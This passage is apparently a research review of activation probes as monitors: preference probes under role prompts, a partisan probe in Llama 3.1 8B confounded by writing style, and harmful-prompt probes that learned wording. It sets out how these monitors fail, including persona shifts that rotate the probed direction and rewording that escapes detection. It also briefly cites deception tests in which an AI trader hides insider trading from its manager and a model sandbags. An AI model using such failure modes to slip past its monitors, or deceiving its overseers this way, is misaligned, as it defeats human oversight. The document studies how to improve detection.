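A role describes a character, and the model must infer much of what that character would like. The researchers assigned the model four roles and measured its utilities over 2,500 tasks under each one. The frozen probe's predictions correlated with the new utilities at 0.74 for Glenn, a practical man from Cedar Rapids, and at 0.73 for Celestine, a devotee of beauty who finds mathematics repulsive. The correlation was 0.38 for a villain called Mortivex and −0.16 for a sadist called Damien Kross.

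Only the sadist role truly reversed the model's preferences, making harmful requests its favourite topic by far, so the probe failed on the largest moral change in the experiment. Its score may have been negative because the role did not affect it and it went on measuring the model's default preferences. Gilg and colleagues later found that the model's utilities as the sadist correlate at −0.146 with its default ones, so a probe that measured only the defaults would also score slightly below zero. The negative sign is therefore not enough to show that the probe detected the change but got its direction wrong.

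In the later paper the probe did better on the sadist, reaching a correlation of 0.243. Gilg and colleagues used a different set of tasks and read the activations at a neighbouring token, and either change could explain the difference. They also trained a separate probe for each of seven roles, including the default assistant. Each probe predicted the preferences of every other role better than the similarity between the two roles' preferences would explain, so some information about preferences carries over between roles. But a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance, and it would be hard to trust a detector whose sign depends on details such as the choice of tasks or token.

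The result also depends on where the activations are read. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and put a compliant answer to each in the model's turn. At the end of that answer, the harmless versions scored 4.52 higher by default, while the harmful ones scored 1.15 higher under the sadist role. At the end of the user's message, before any answer, the sadist role shrank the gap towards zero but didn't reverse it. In Qwen, the gap didn't reverse at either point. The only correct reversal came after the harmful text was complete, when an output classifier could have detected the harm from the text itself.

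### A direction that turns with the role

A likely cause of these failures is that the direction depends on the role. Researchers usually find the direction for a character trait by comparing two classes of responses, as in Anthropic's *persona vectors*, mostly with the model in its default role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, repeated the extraction with models in other roles. The direction for assertiveness, for example, differed from role to role. These differences went together with differences in how well probes worked and in how steering changed behaviour.

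A small calculation shows how this would affect a detector. Suppose that *w*, a vector of length 1, is the direction for approval under the default prompt, and that a role turns the direction by 60 degrees. If a prompt in that role produces a shift of size 2 along the turned direction, the detector, which still projects onto *w*, reads

2 × cos 60° = 1

With an alarm threshold of 1.5, the probe would detect a shift of this size in the default role but miss it in the new one. At an angle of 90 degrees the probe would read zero, and at larger angles it would show a shift in the wrong direction.

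Halving every reading would not by itself lower a correlation, because correlations ignore scale. But activations also vary along *w* for reasons unrelated to preference, and this variation doesn't shrink when the preference direction turns away. If σ² is the variance of this unrelated part relative to that of the preference signal, the correlation at an angle θ is

r = cos θ / √(cos² θ + σ²)

The probe's 0.86 in the default role implies that σ² is about 0.35, which gives a correlation of 0.64 at 60 degrees. The formula also works backwards, from each role's correlation to the angle that would produce it:

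| Role | Correlation | Angle that would produce it | Reading of a shift of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 0.86 | 0° | 2.0 |
| Practical Midwesterner | 0.74 | 49° | 1.3 |
| Devotee of beauty | 0.73 | 51° | 1.3 |
| Villain | 0.38 | 76° | 0.5 |
| Sadist | −0.16 | 96° | −0.2 |

These angles were not measured, and noisier utilities under a role would lower the correlation even if the direction did not turn. The negative correlation in the last row still means little, because a complete reversal of the direction would have given −0.86.

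Gilg and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.09 between their seven probes, or an angle of about 85 degrees. The formula predicts that such probes should transfer from one role to another at only about 0.15, but they averaged about 0.44. The weights of a ridge probe depend on what else varies in the activations as well as on where the signal lies, so two probes can point in different directions and still make similar predictions. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to transfer, and anyone building a detector would have to test transfer directly.

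There was almost no transfer when the researchers gave Qwen a sadistic persona through further training instead of a prompt. The probe trained on the default model had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadistic model's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadistic model had a correlation of 0.05 with the default model's preferences.

Two studies of how models represent roles suggest why the probe worked better under mild ones. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B as its default assistant, in four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog) and as the writer of a story. At the middle of the three layers they studied, the default assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the assigned roles and only 7 with the stories. When the model takes on a role, it seems to keep a core of the assistant's features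 and add features specific to that role, with more added in later layers. A probe trained on the assistant could therefore keep working as long as the role left the relevant features in place.

*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) examined about 2,000 roles in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and concluded that the activations for these roles lie on a curved surface. In Llama 3.1 8B, distances along the surface correctly predicted which of two roles behaved more like a third in 68.2% of cases, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distances. Fictional characters and people with rare combinations of traits sat in isolated regions of the surface. A single straight direction would presumably fit worst in those regions, and a sadist would probably be found there too. But the gain was only six percentage points, so curvature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

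### Training on several roles

If the problem is that the probe's direction was fitted to one role, training on more roles should help. The MATS team tested this by keeping the total at 2,000 training tasks and varying only how many roles they came from. The average correlation on other roles rose from 0.49 with one training role to 0.67 with three and 0.71 with four, so the gain came from variety, not more data. The choice of training role also mattered. A probe trained on the villain reached a correlation of 0.68 on the sadist, where the default probe had failed.

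Roles can also help decide which parts of the activations a probe should use. In a study of deception, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions in eight deceptive roles, seven honest ones and its default role. They averaged the activations for each role, found the three directions along which these averages varied most, and trained probes only on an answer's position along those directions. On datasets not used for training, these probes mostly did better than probes trained on the full activations, but they sometimes did worse on test questions from the training dataset.

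The method gave similar results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ignoring most of the activation seems to remove many spurious directions. One could build a political version from liberal and conservative roles, but it might detect open role-play better than it detects unstated changes in the model's decisions.

Training a probe on varied prompts protects it only against the kinds of change included in the training. After their ethics direction flipped on "opposite day", Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe for factual answers on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it would work under either. They then replayed a conversation in which the model makes mystical claims about chakras. The probe's scores stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but reversed for questions about chakras, so that false answers scored as factual. The model's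 own answers changed in the same way. It still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, but its accuracy on chakras fell from 77.8% to zero. A detector that used a fixed set of questions on other subjects would have missed almost all of this change.

Lampinen and colleagues also found evidence that the scores depend more on the role the model is playing than on the subject of the text. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The scores changed much less during a science-fiction story about a conscious language model.

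### Steering the choices

The MATS team tested whether the preference direction influences Gemma's choices by adding it to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. They used 300 task pairs on which the model's choice had been uncertain. Steering at 3% of the activation's norm shifted the probability of choosing the first task by about 17%, while random directions had no effect on average. When the model rated single tasks instead, steering at the marker that opens the model's turn moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good".

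Gilg and colleagues got a far stronger effect by steering at layer 23. As they varied the steering strength, the chance that Gemma chose the favoured task went from about 1% to about 99%, although they chose the range of strengths after seeing the results. Steering also worked in the assigned roles, and could even make Gemma pick a harmless task in the sadist role. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't just represent obeying the role.

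The steering result did not carry over to Qwen 3.5 122B. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, but in a pilot with ten pairs, steering moved the probability of a choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma.

The opposite experiment, removing the preference direction, may matter more for detection. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. They note that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too little to have an effect, but the simplest interpretation is that the model can make its choices without this direction. If so, a prompt could change the model's choices without changing the projection score.

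### From favourite tasks to political positions

Choosing a task is different from taking a position. A model might pick an essay against rent control because it prefers essays to programming, and it might come to favour rent control without changing which tasks it picks. The low rank of harmful requests suggests that the utilities partly reflect something moral, but the high rank of mathematics isn't evidence of this.

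The direction is also very general. The score along it rises and falls with a professed love of cheese, and Gilg and colleagues found that the direction separates true statements from false ones. A detector based on it could therefore flag prompts with no moral or political content, and the score alone would not show why.

Gilg and colleagues applied their probe to politics in an appendix. They turned survey items into first-person statements of Democratic or Republican opinion and placed these in the model's turn. They then compared the probe's scores under a prompt that made the model a progressive Democrat with those under a prompt that made it a conservative Republican. In Qwen, the partisan prompts reversed which side's statements scored higher. In Gemma, the gap between the two sides was large under the Democrat prompt but close to zero under the Republican one, so a model in the conservative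 role would have looked indifferent between the two sides.

With no role assigned, a probe on text embeddings was about as good as the internal probe at telling the two sides apart. The researchers had also written the opinions into the model's turn, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score would predict the positions the model takes when it answers freely. The original procedure could test this with pairs of policies instead of pairs of tasks, asking the model which policy to recommend.

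### Distance from the default assistant

It is also possible to ignore the content of a shift and measure only how far a model has moved from its usual role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations over the responses in each role and computed

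axis = average for the default assistant − average over the assigned roles

The lower a response projects onto this axis, the further the model is from its default persona.

To test whether this distance predicts harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions and measured the projection of each answer. They then followed each exchange with 440 harmful questions. The further the model had been from its default persona, the more often it gave harmful answers. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for 15–27% of the variance.

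Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end of the axis, so a normal reading is fairly reassuring about this kind of harm. A low reading is ambiguous, because "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the default but the demon gives harmful answers more often. A left-wing and a right-wing activist might likewise be equally far from the default. A model that favoured one party's job applicants while keeping its usual helpful manner might not move along the axis at all.

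Much of this reading can also be predicted from the user's messages, without looking inside the model. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, and computed a text embedding of each user message. The embedding of the latest message alone explained 53–77% of the variance in the projection of the model's next answer. Anything the internal reading adds to the text must be in the remaining 23–47%, some of which is noise.

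To measure how much the projection adds to what the text already shows, one could predict the projection from the text, subtract the prediction, and check whether the remainder still predicts harmful answers. The correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 are for the whole projection, so they don't show how much it adds. The check would be most useful for models with a concealed system prompt. The simulated conversations had no system prompt, so the user's messages were the main source of variation.

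The direction of the axis also varies with language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish (24 degrees) to 0.378 for Swahili (68 degrees), while the axes from two separate English runs were only 14 degrees apart. A shift of size 2 along the Swahili axis would therefore measure about 0.76 on the English one.

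A threshold set in English doesn't carry over to other languages either. Lu and colleagues pushed the model back towards the assistant when its projection fell below a set limit. When Yoo and colleagues applied the English limit to the other 30 languages, the model's default state fell below it in every one. An alarm set at that level would go off constantly for people who write in those languages, even if the model had taken on no role and its positions had not changed.

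## A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B that also reads writing style

Even in English, a probe can misclassify prompts as partisan while the model's answers stay balanced. Tam trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's instruction-following model, to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. When Tam later applied it to ordinary prompts, it scored nearly all of them as Republican, although the model answered them without taking a side. The two papers on this work also point to different conclusions about whether the partisan direction still influences the model's writing.

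### What the probe learned from tweets

The training data were 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from September 2016 to February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. Tam recorded the residual stream at each tweet's last token in all 32 layers of the model and fitted a logistic-regression probe for each layer. Probes on the earliest layers did little better than guessing. By layer 14 the AUC had passed 0.92, and it rose only slightly after that. Tam chose layer 18 for the main experiments because the direction had stabilized by then and enough layers remained for a change there to affect the output.

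Four figures describe how well the parties can be told apart:

| Method | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer 18 | AUC 0.945 | How often a random Republican tweet scores above a random Democratic one, apparently including tweets used for training |
| Same probe, cross-validated | AUC 0.935 | The same, on tweets left out of training |
| Difference of class means at layer 18 | AUC 0.715 | The same, with a direction computed from the two parties' averages |
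| Asking the model | 64.4% correct | How often the model names the author's party from the tweet's text |

The last figure is an accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The average scores and standard deviations in Tam's second paper allow a rough conversion. If each party's scores follow a bell curve, a threshold at zero would classify about 88% of Democratic and 80% of Republican tweets correctly, or 84% on average. By that estimate, the probe is about 20 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers.

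Tam concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show. That may be true, but the probe learned from nearly 200,000 labelled tweets, while the model got no examples. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same labelled tweets using only their words, but Tam doesn't report one.

Such a baseline can account for much of a probe's success. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave the same Llama model conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, and predicted from its activations which of the two it would obey. Their best probe was right 97% of the time on balanced data. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side had asked for what was right 80% of the time. The activations therefore added 17 points over this baseline, compared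 with 47 over chance.

Tam also doesn't report splitting the tweets by author. Without such a split, the same members would appear in both the training and the test data, since each has hundreds of tweets on average. Tam mentions that the Republican senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, as an example of a tweet with no partisan content. A probe trained on this greeting from other years could still label it Republican. Testing on members whose tweets were all kept out of training would show how much of the AUC comes from such personal habits.

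The label also limits what the score can mean, because it records the writer's party and the model takes no position while it processes a tweet. A high score means that the activation resembles those for Republican members' tweets. The resemblance may come from a policy, a target of criticism or a way of writing. Tam interprets the direction as part of the model's representation of its user, but the experiments didn't vary the user's politics.

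### Why the difference of means did worse

The 0.715 and 0.945 figures both come from projecting each activation onto a single vector, so the gap between them shows that subtracting the averages was a poor way to find that vector. Tam instead takes the gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the parties' averages differ by 1 in each of two entries of the activation. The first entry varies a lot from tweet to tweet for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 5, and the second varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of means gives both entries equal weight, so the noise in the first hides the signal in the second, and the AUC is only 0.61. A better direction takes the noise into account:

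w = Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_D)

Here μ_R and μ_D are the two parties' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within a party. In the example, this formula divides the difference in each entry by that entry's variance, which raises the AUC to 0.92 while still using one direction.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the same pattern in real activations. Balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.97 for the corrected version and 0.92 for logistic regression. The uncorrected and corrected directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.022, so a new kind of prompt may affect one and not the other.

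### Steering towards either party

To see whether the direction influences the output, Tam steered the model on 150 prompts, mostly the openings of sentences on disputed issues. The added vector was 15–30% as long as the activation. Tam shows the results for five political prompts:

| Opening | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Give everyone fairer, more effective care | Be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
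| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Raise earnings for 41 million workers | Cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Be reckless | Raise costs for people with existing illnesses |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A "grave threat" to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though a larger court would be constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | The progressive wing, as a champion of workers | The radical left |

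Steering the model left and right produced opposite positions on Medicare for All and the minimum wage. It changed the description of Sanders more than the facts. Both Obamacare answers opposed repeal and differed only in the authorities they cited, which were a Democratic senator when the model was steered left and three medical charities when it was steered right. The Supreme Court answers were roughly backwards, since the left-steered answer opposed adding seats, a proposal that came from the left.

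The model also invented evidence. When steered right on Medicare for All, it said a Republican congressman had predicted a 20–30% tax increase, and when steered left on the Supreme Court, it attributed a quotation to Barack Obama. Both people are real, but Tam could not trace the statements to them. Steering also affected some prompts that weren't openly political. Asked where to move, the model suggested Portland and Seattle when steered left and Oklahoma City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan change.

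Tam also tried removing the direction, which should have made the answers more neutral if the model's partisanship lay there. The model then produced a plain biography of Sanders, but it wrote that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care" and responded to Obamacare with a warning of a public health crisis. Tam suggests that partisan information may also lie in other directions, or that later layers may restore it.

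These examples show that a push along the direction can change a stance, but not how reliably. Tam doesn't report how many prompts the stance changed on, or show outputs without steering or with a push of the same size in a random direction. The random-direction comparison matters because any large push can disturb a model. The high AUC doesn't show that steering is reliable either. In one test by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the developer only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while an average of four other probes raised it to 53.0%.

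### A Republican score for balanced answers

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the instruct model with the base model from before its training as an assistant. Tam gave both models 84 prompts on politics, history, science and everyday matters, and projected their activations at layer 18 onto the direction from the first paper:

| Text | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
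| Democratic tweets | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Republican tweets | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| 84 prompts, instruct model | 0.169 | 0.070 |
| 84 prompts, base model | 0.101 | 0.235 |

The average prompt in the instruct model scored more than twice as high as the average Republican tweet and, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, higher than about 82% of Republican tweets. But the model didn't write like a Republican. It called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and gave arguments on each side. It described the conservative Heritage Foundation from the outside, while the base model had written as the foundation.

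Balanced wording doesn't prove that the model is neutral. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that a model trained only to use an equal tone on opposed prompts learned to hedge, refuse and present both sides instead of answering helpfully. But other studies suggest that models lean left, not right. Tam suggests that these results may come from questionnaires that force the model to agree or disagree. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discussed contentious topics. Either way, the Republican score of 0.169 is hard to explain as the model's stance.

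### Where the 0.169 comes from

To find out what produced the score, Tam used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which exactly 64 are active for any text. To the feature directions *dᵢ*, weighted by their activity *fᵢ*, it adds a vector *b* that is the same for every text, so the projection score splits into three parts:

s = b·w + Σ fᵢ(dᵢ·w) + error

| Part of the score | Average over the 84 prompts | Share |
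|---|---|---|
| Constant, b·w | 0.114 | 68% |
| All active features together | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.014 | 8% |
| Total | 0.169 | 100% |

The autoencoder learned the constant from the congressional tweets, and Tam takes it to show where those tweets lie on the partisan axis. But the constant is larger than both parties' average scores, −0.086 and 0.080, so it can't be the average score of all the tweets, which must lie between those two values.

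The constant also can't explain why the prompts score higher than the tweets, because it is part of every tweet's score too. With equal numbers of tweets from each party, the average tweet would score about −0.003, so the features and the error would have to contribute about −0.117, compared with 0.055 for the prompts. The whole difference of 0.172 therefore comes from the features and the error, which look minor in Tam's breakdown.

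Feature 32143 contributes about 0.032 per prompt, or 79% of the features' total, and makes the largest contribution on 83 of the 84 prompts. The tweets that activate it most strongly cover varied subjects, including Afghanistan, border security and civil rights, but they all use numbered points, cited sources and official-sounding language. Republicans wrote 18 of them and Democrats wrote 2. Tam concludes that the feature represents a formal, itemised style that the instruct model also uses, and that this style counts as Republican only because it was mostly Republicans who used it in these tweets.

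If so, the partisan direction contains a spurious direction for style, much as probes for harmful prompts can pick up on wording. The explanation is plausible, but 79% is too high an estimate of how much it covers. About 34 features push the score to the right by 0.232 in total, and about 30 push it to the left by 0.191, which leaves a net push of only 0.041. Feature 32143 accounts for 79% of that net push, but only 14% of the total push to the right and about a fifth of the full 0.169.

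The label "formal style" also rests on reading a small number of tweets. The feature was the largest contributor on every prompt except one about cooking a steak, and the model answered that one with a numbered list too. Perhaps the feature responds to something narrower, such as institutional language. Asking the same questions with instructions to answer formally or casually, and recording the feature each time, would help settle this.

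### What a detector would make of it

Zero is a sensible threshold for tweets because it lies almost exactly halfway between the two parties' average scores. But the instruct model's prompts scored from −0.011 to 0.388, and almost all scores were positive, so a detector that flagged positive scores as Republican would flag nearly every prompt. The AUC of 0.935 covers only tweets, so it does not reflect this problem.

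Subtracting each question's score under a baseline prompt would cancel the constant and stop most of these alarms, but a change in style would still shift the score. Suppose a developer adds the instruction "Answer in one casual sentence" and this switches feature 32143 off. The score falls by about 0.032, a fifth of the distance between the average Democratic and Republican tweet, and the detector registers a move to the left although the model's positions have not changed.

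Averaging over many questions makes this error easier to mistake for a finding, because it reduces random variation but not an effect of style that is the same on every question. If the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of 0.07 across questions, the average over 84 questions has a standard error of about 0.008. A uniform shift of 0.032 is then about four standard errors from zero.

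Including changes of style among the harmless prompts used to set the threshold would prevent many false alarms, but it would also widen the threshold, so the detector would miss political shifts smaller than the effects of style. Tam didn't measure the score under prompts that changed the model's positions, so the size of a real shift on this scale is unknown.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, ran the kind of test that would measure the effect of style. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual post. A probe for correct answers, trained only on the textbook versions, lost about 0.10 in AUC on the other styles. It lost more on other exam collections,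 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another.

A political version could rewrite each tweet in several styles while keeping its position fixed. Mishra and colleagues computed the AUC separately for each style, and that AUC doesn't change if every score in the style rises by the same amount. To catch an offset like Tam's, the political version would also have to compare scores between styles, for example by checking whether a formal Democratic tweet scores above a casual Republican one.

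### Did alignment training cut the link to the output?

Tam concludes from the comparison with the base model that alignment training, which turned the base model into the instruct model, left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the model's output. If that were right, a high score would no longer predict partisan output, and the direction would be a poor basis for a detector.

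The main evidence is a steering experiment with five features. Two represent political content (attacks on President Biden and progressive advocacy), and three represent ways of writing. Tam added each feature's direction to layer 18 of the base and instruct models at several strengths, on 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature at the highest strength, the base model's text called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model's text described their purpose. The instruct model's text stayed balanced throughout the experiment.

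The models do differ in this way, but the printed examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Without steering, the base model already wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". With the progressive feature added, it began with the same words and then turned to a different policy. It also already approved of the diversity programmes before Tam steered it towards progressive advocacy. Among the printed examples, the base model clearly changed sides only in the anti-Biden one.

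Tam also points out that steering shifted the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and takes this to mean that the instruct model's representation still responds while its output doesn't. But the shift follows from arithmetic. Adding a vector *d* at strength α changes the score by

(h + αd)·w − h·w = α(d·w)

The activation *h* drops out, so the result would be the same in any model, even one with random weights. A better test would measure the score several layers later to see whether each model had kept, amplified or removed the change.

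The reported shifts also don't quite fit the rest of the paper. A strength of 6 along a direction of length 1 should move the score by 6, but Tam reports 12. For feature 32143, the alignment of 0.027 used in the decomposition would give a shift of 0.16, but the reported shift is 0.44. The ratios between the shifts may still be informative, but the size of each shift is uncertain.

Those ratios suggest a simpler explanation, that the instruct model didn't respond because the single-feature pushes were too weak. At the same strength, the full partisan direction moved the score by 12 and the strongest single feature by only 1.46, about an eighth as much. In the first paper, pushes along the full direction did reverse some of the instruct model's positions, so training weakened the link but didn't cut it completely. Tam instead explains the reversals by calling the neutrality a mask that such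 a push can bypass.

Tam included the full direction as a control in the second experiment, so the most useful comparison would be between the texts the two models produced when pushed along it. The paper gives the score shifts for this control but none of the texts.

The choice of features may also have made a null result more likely. Tam chose features that predicted an author's party well and identified them from the tweets that activated them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that features which respond to a pattern in the input often don't produce it in the output. Keeping only features with a measurable effect on the next token made steering work two to three times as well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) adds that an autoencoder often splits one concept among several similar features,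 and that steering with several of them together usually works better than steering with one. A single feature for anti-Biden rhetoric may therefore capture too little of the concept to shift a model that resists taking sides.

The prompt format could also have affected the results. In the first paper, the instruct model continued the opening "Medicare for All would" directly, sometimes as a news article with a byline. In the second, it answered the same opening like an assistant, starting with a definition. Tam doesn't say whether either experiment used the chat format, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. If only the second did, the format may have contributed to the balanced text. It could also have narrowed the range of scores, because every prompt would have ended in the same tokens.

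The claim that the partisan structure survived training unchanged has less support than the steering result. Tam read the base model with a probe and an autoencoder made for the instruct model, and acknowledges that the base model's scores can't be taken as partisan without a probe trained on that model. The post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that autoencoders carried over well in two model families but not in a third, and none of the three was Llama 3.1. Tam also used the same fixed set of vectors for both models, so the feature directions being "intact" means little.

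The five political features were occasionally active in the base model but never in the instruct model on any of the 84 prompts. This could mean that training changed the representation itself and not only its link to the output. However, the autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features, so a political feature could be present but fall just below the cutoff.

A gap between what a probe detects and what a model writes can also exist without alignment training. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied two small models that appear to be base models, and removed features that supported a probe's score but not the next token. In Gemma 2 2B, this cut the toxicity probe's score from 103 to 41 without changing the next token on any prompt. For truthfulness, the next token changed on 25% of prompts, so how separate the probe's score is from the model's output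 depends on the concept.

Where training does make a model less responsive to prompts, the loss may be gradual. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models towards one side of six dimensions. A prompt could easily move the models either way at first, but moving them to the other side became progressively harder. On most questions where a prompt failed to move the model, the model could also no longer identify which answer belonged to the other side. The experiment used one-sided training rather than training for balance, but its result is closer to a change in both representation and output than to a loss of the connection between them. Repeating its measurements at several stages between Llama's base and instruct versions, with a new partisan probe at each stage, would show whether the representation or the output changes first.

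## Probes for harmful prompts that learned wording

Tam's partisan direction captured a formal writing style along with party politics. Researchers have looked for this kind of error much more thoroughly in probes for harmful prompts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. These probes work like political ones, but with the labels harmful and harmless instead of liberal and conservative.

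Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the last layer's residual stream at each prompt's last token and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that uses the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They trained each probe on up to 500 prompts from a public collection of harmful prompts and up to 500 from a public collection of harmless ones. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections was above 98% for every model.

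### The drop on new collections

Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on datasets that hadn't been used to train them. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The harmless test prompts came from Dolly, and the harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. A good probe would flag almost none of the Dolly prompts and almost all of the others.

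| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
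| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

No probe caught more than 43.4% of the harmful prompts in either new collection, and probes on larger models did no better than those on smaller ones. Lowering the threshold would probably not have helped much, because nine of the 14 probes flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful HarmBench ones.

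The form of the prompts may explain this result. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would score almost perfectly on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca but miss nearly all the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their other experiments also suggest that the probes learned wording.

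One of these compared the probes with naive Bayes, a method that uses only the text. It counts how often each word, or short run of words, occurs in each class. For classes of equal size, it scores a prompt by adding up

log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

over all its words. With single words and pairs of words, accuracy on familiar data was 84–100%, and mostly above 95%. So the familiar test is too easy to show whether a probe has learned anything beyond vocabulary. It doesn't follow that the probes relied on the same words, and Wang and colleagues didn't report how naive Bayes did on the new collections. A probe on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, was also 94–98% accurate on familiar data.

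### Bombs and bread

A more direct test removes the harm from a prompt but keeps its form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these rewrites as harmful, depending on the model and the training data. Changing the classifier made little difference in Gemma 3 4B, where logistic regression and a small neural network also flagged at least 70% of the rewrites.

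GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench to change their form as well, and the probes flagged only 0–17% of the results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of harmful instructions. They also found that the probes depended on single words, wrongly flagging 40–80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

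The rewrites are strong evidence against the probes, though some were strange. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements and given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. The harmless training prompts probably contained little like this, so the probes may have flagged some rewrites because they were odd, not because of the form of the request.

The paraphrases are weaker evidence, because Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless prompts. On the new collections, the probes had classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whatever they contained. A probe that does this would also score well on harmless paraphrases. Paraphrasing the harmful prompts would have shown whether rewording makes the probes misclassify them.

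When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify prompts directly, they were right on 96.5–100% of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Tam had found the opposite, with the probe far more accurate than the model's own answers, but that probe had been trained on thousands of tweets from the same source. Information about harm may also reach the last token only when the model is asked about it, so a probe would have less information to use on an ordinary prompt.

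A more flexible probe may have the same problem. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) added products of activation entries to a linear probe, which raised accuracy on some categories of harmful prompt by up to 10%. The training and test prompts both came from the WildGuardMix collection, so the gain could come from a better fit to that collection's wording.

### Which directions carry over

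Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in many ways at once, and a probe trained on the full activation can use any of these differences. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to separate the useful differences from the accidental ones. They trained a deception probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using only role-play scenarios in which the model answered honestly or deceptively. They then tested it on three other situations: an AI trader writes its manager a report that hides its use of inside information, the trader keeps up the lie when questioned, and a model deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging).

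Yoo and Skapars averaged each answer's activations at layer 15 and split them into principal components. These are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. With a set S of components, the score of an activation *h* is, up to a constant,

s = Σ wₖ(h·pₖ), summed over the components k in S

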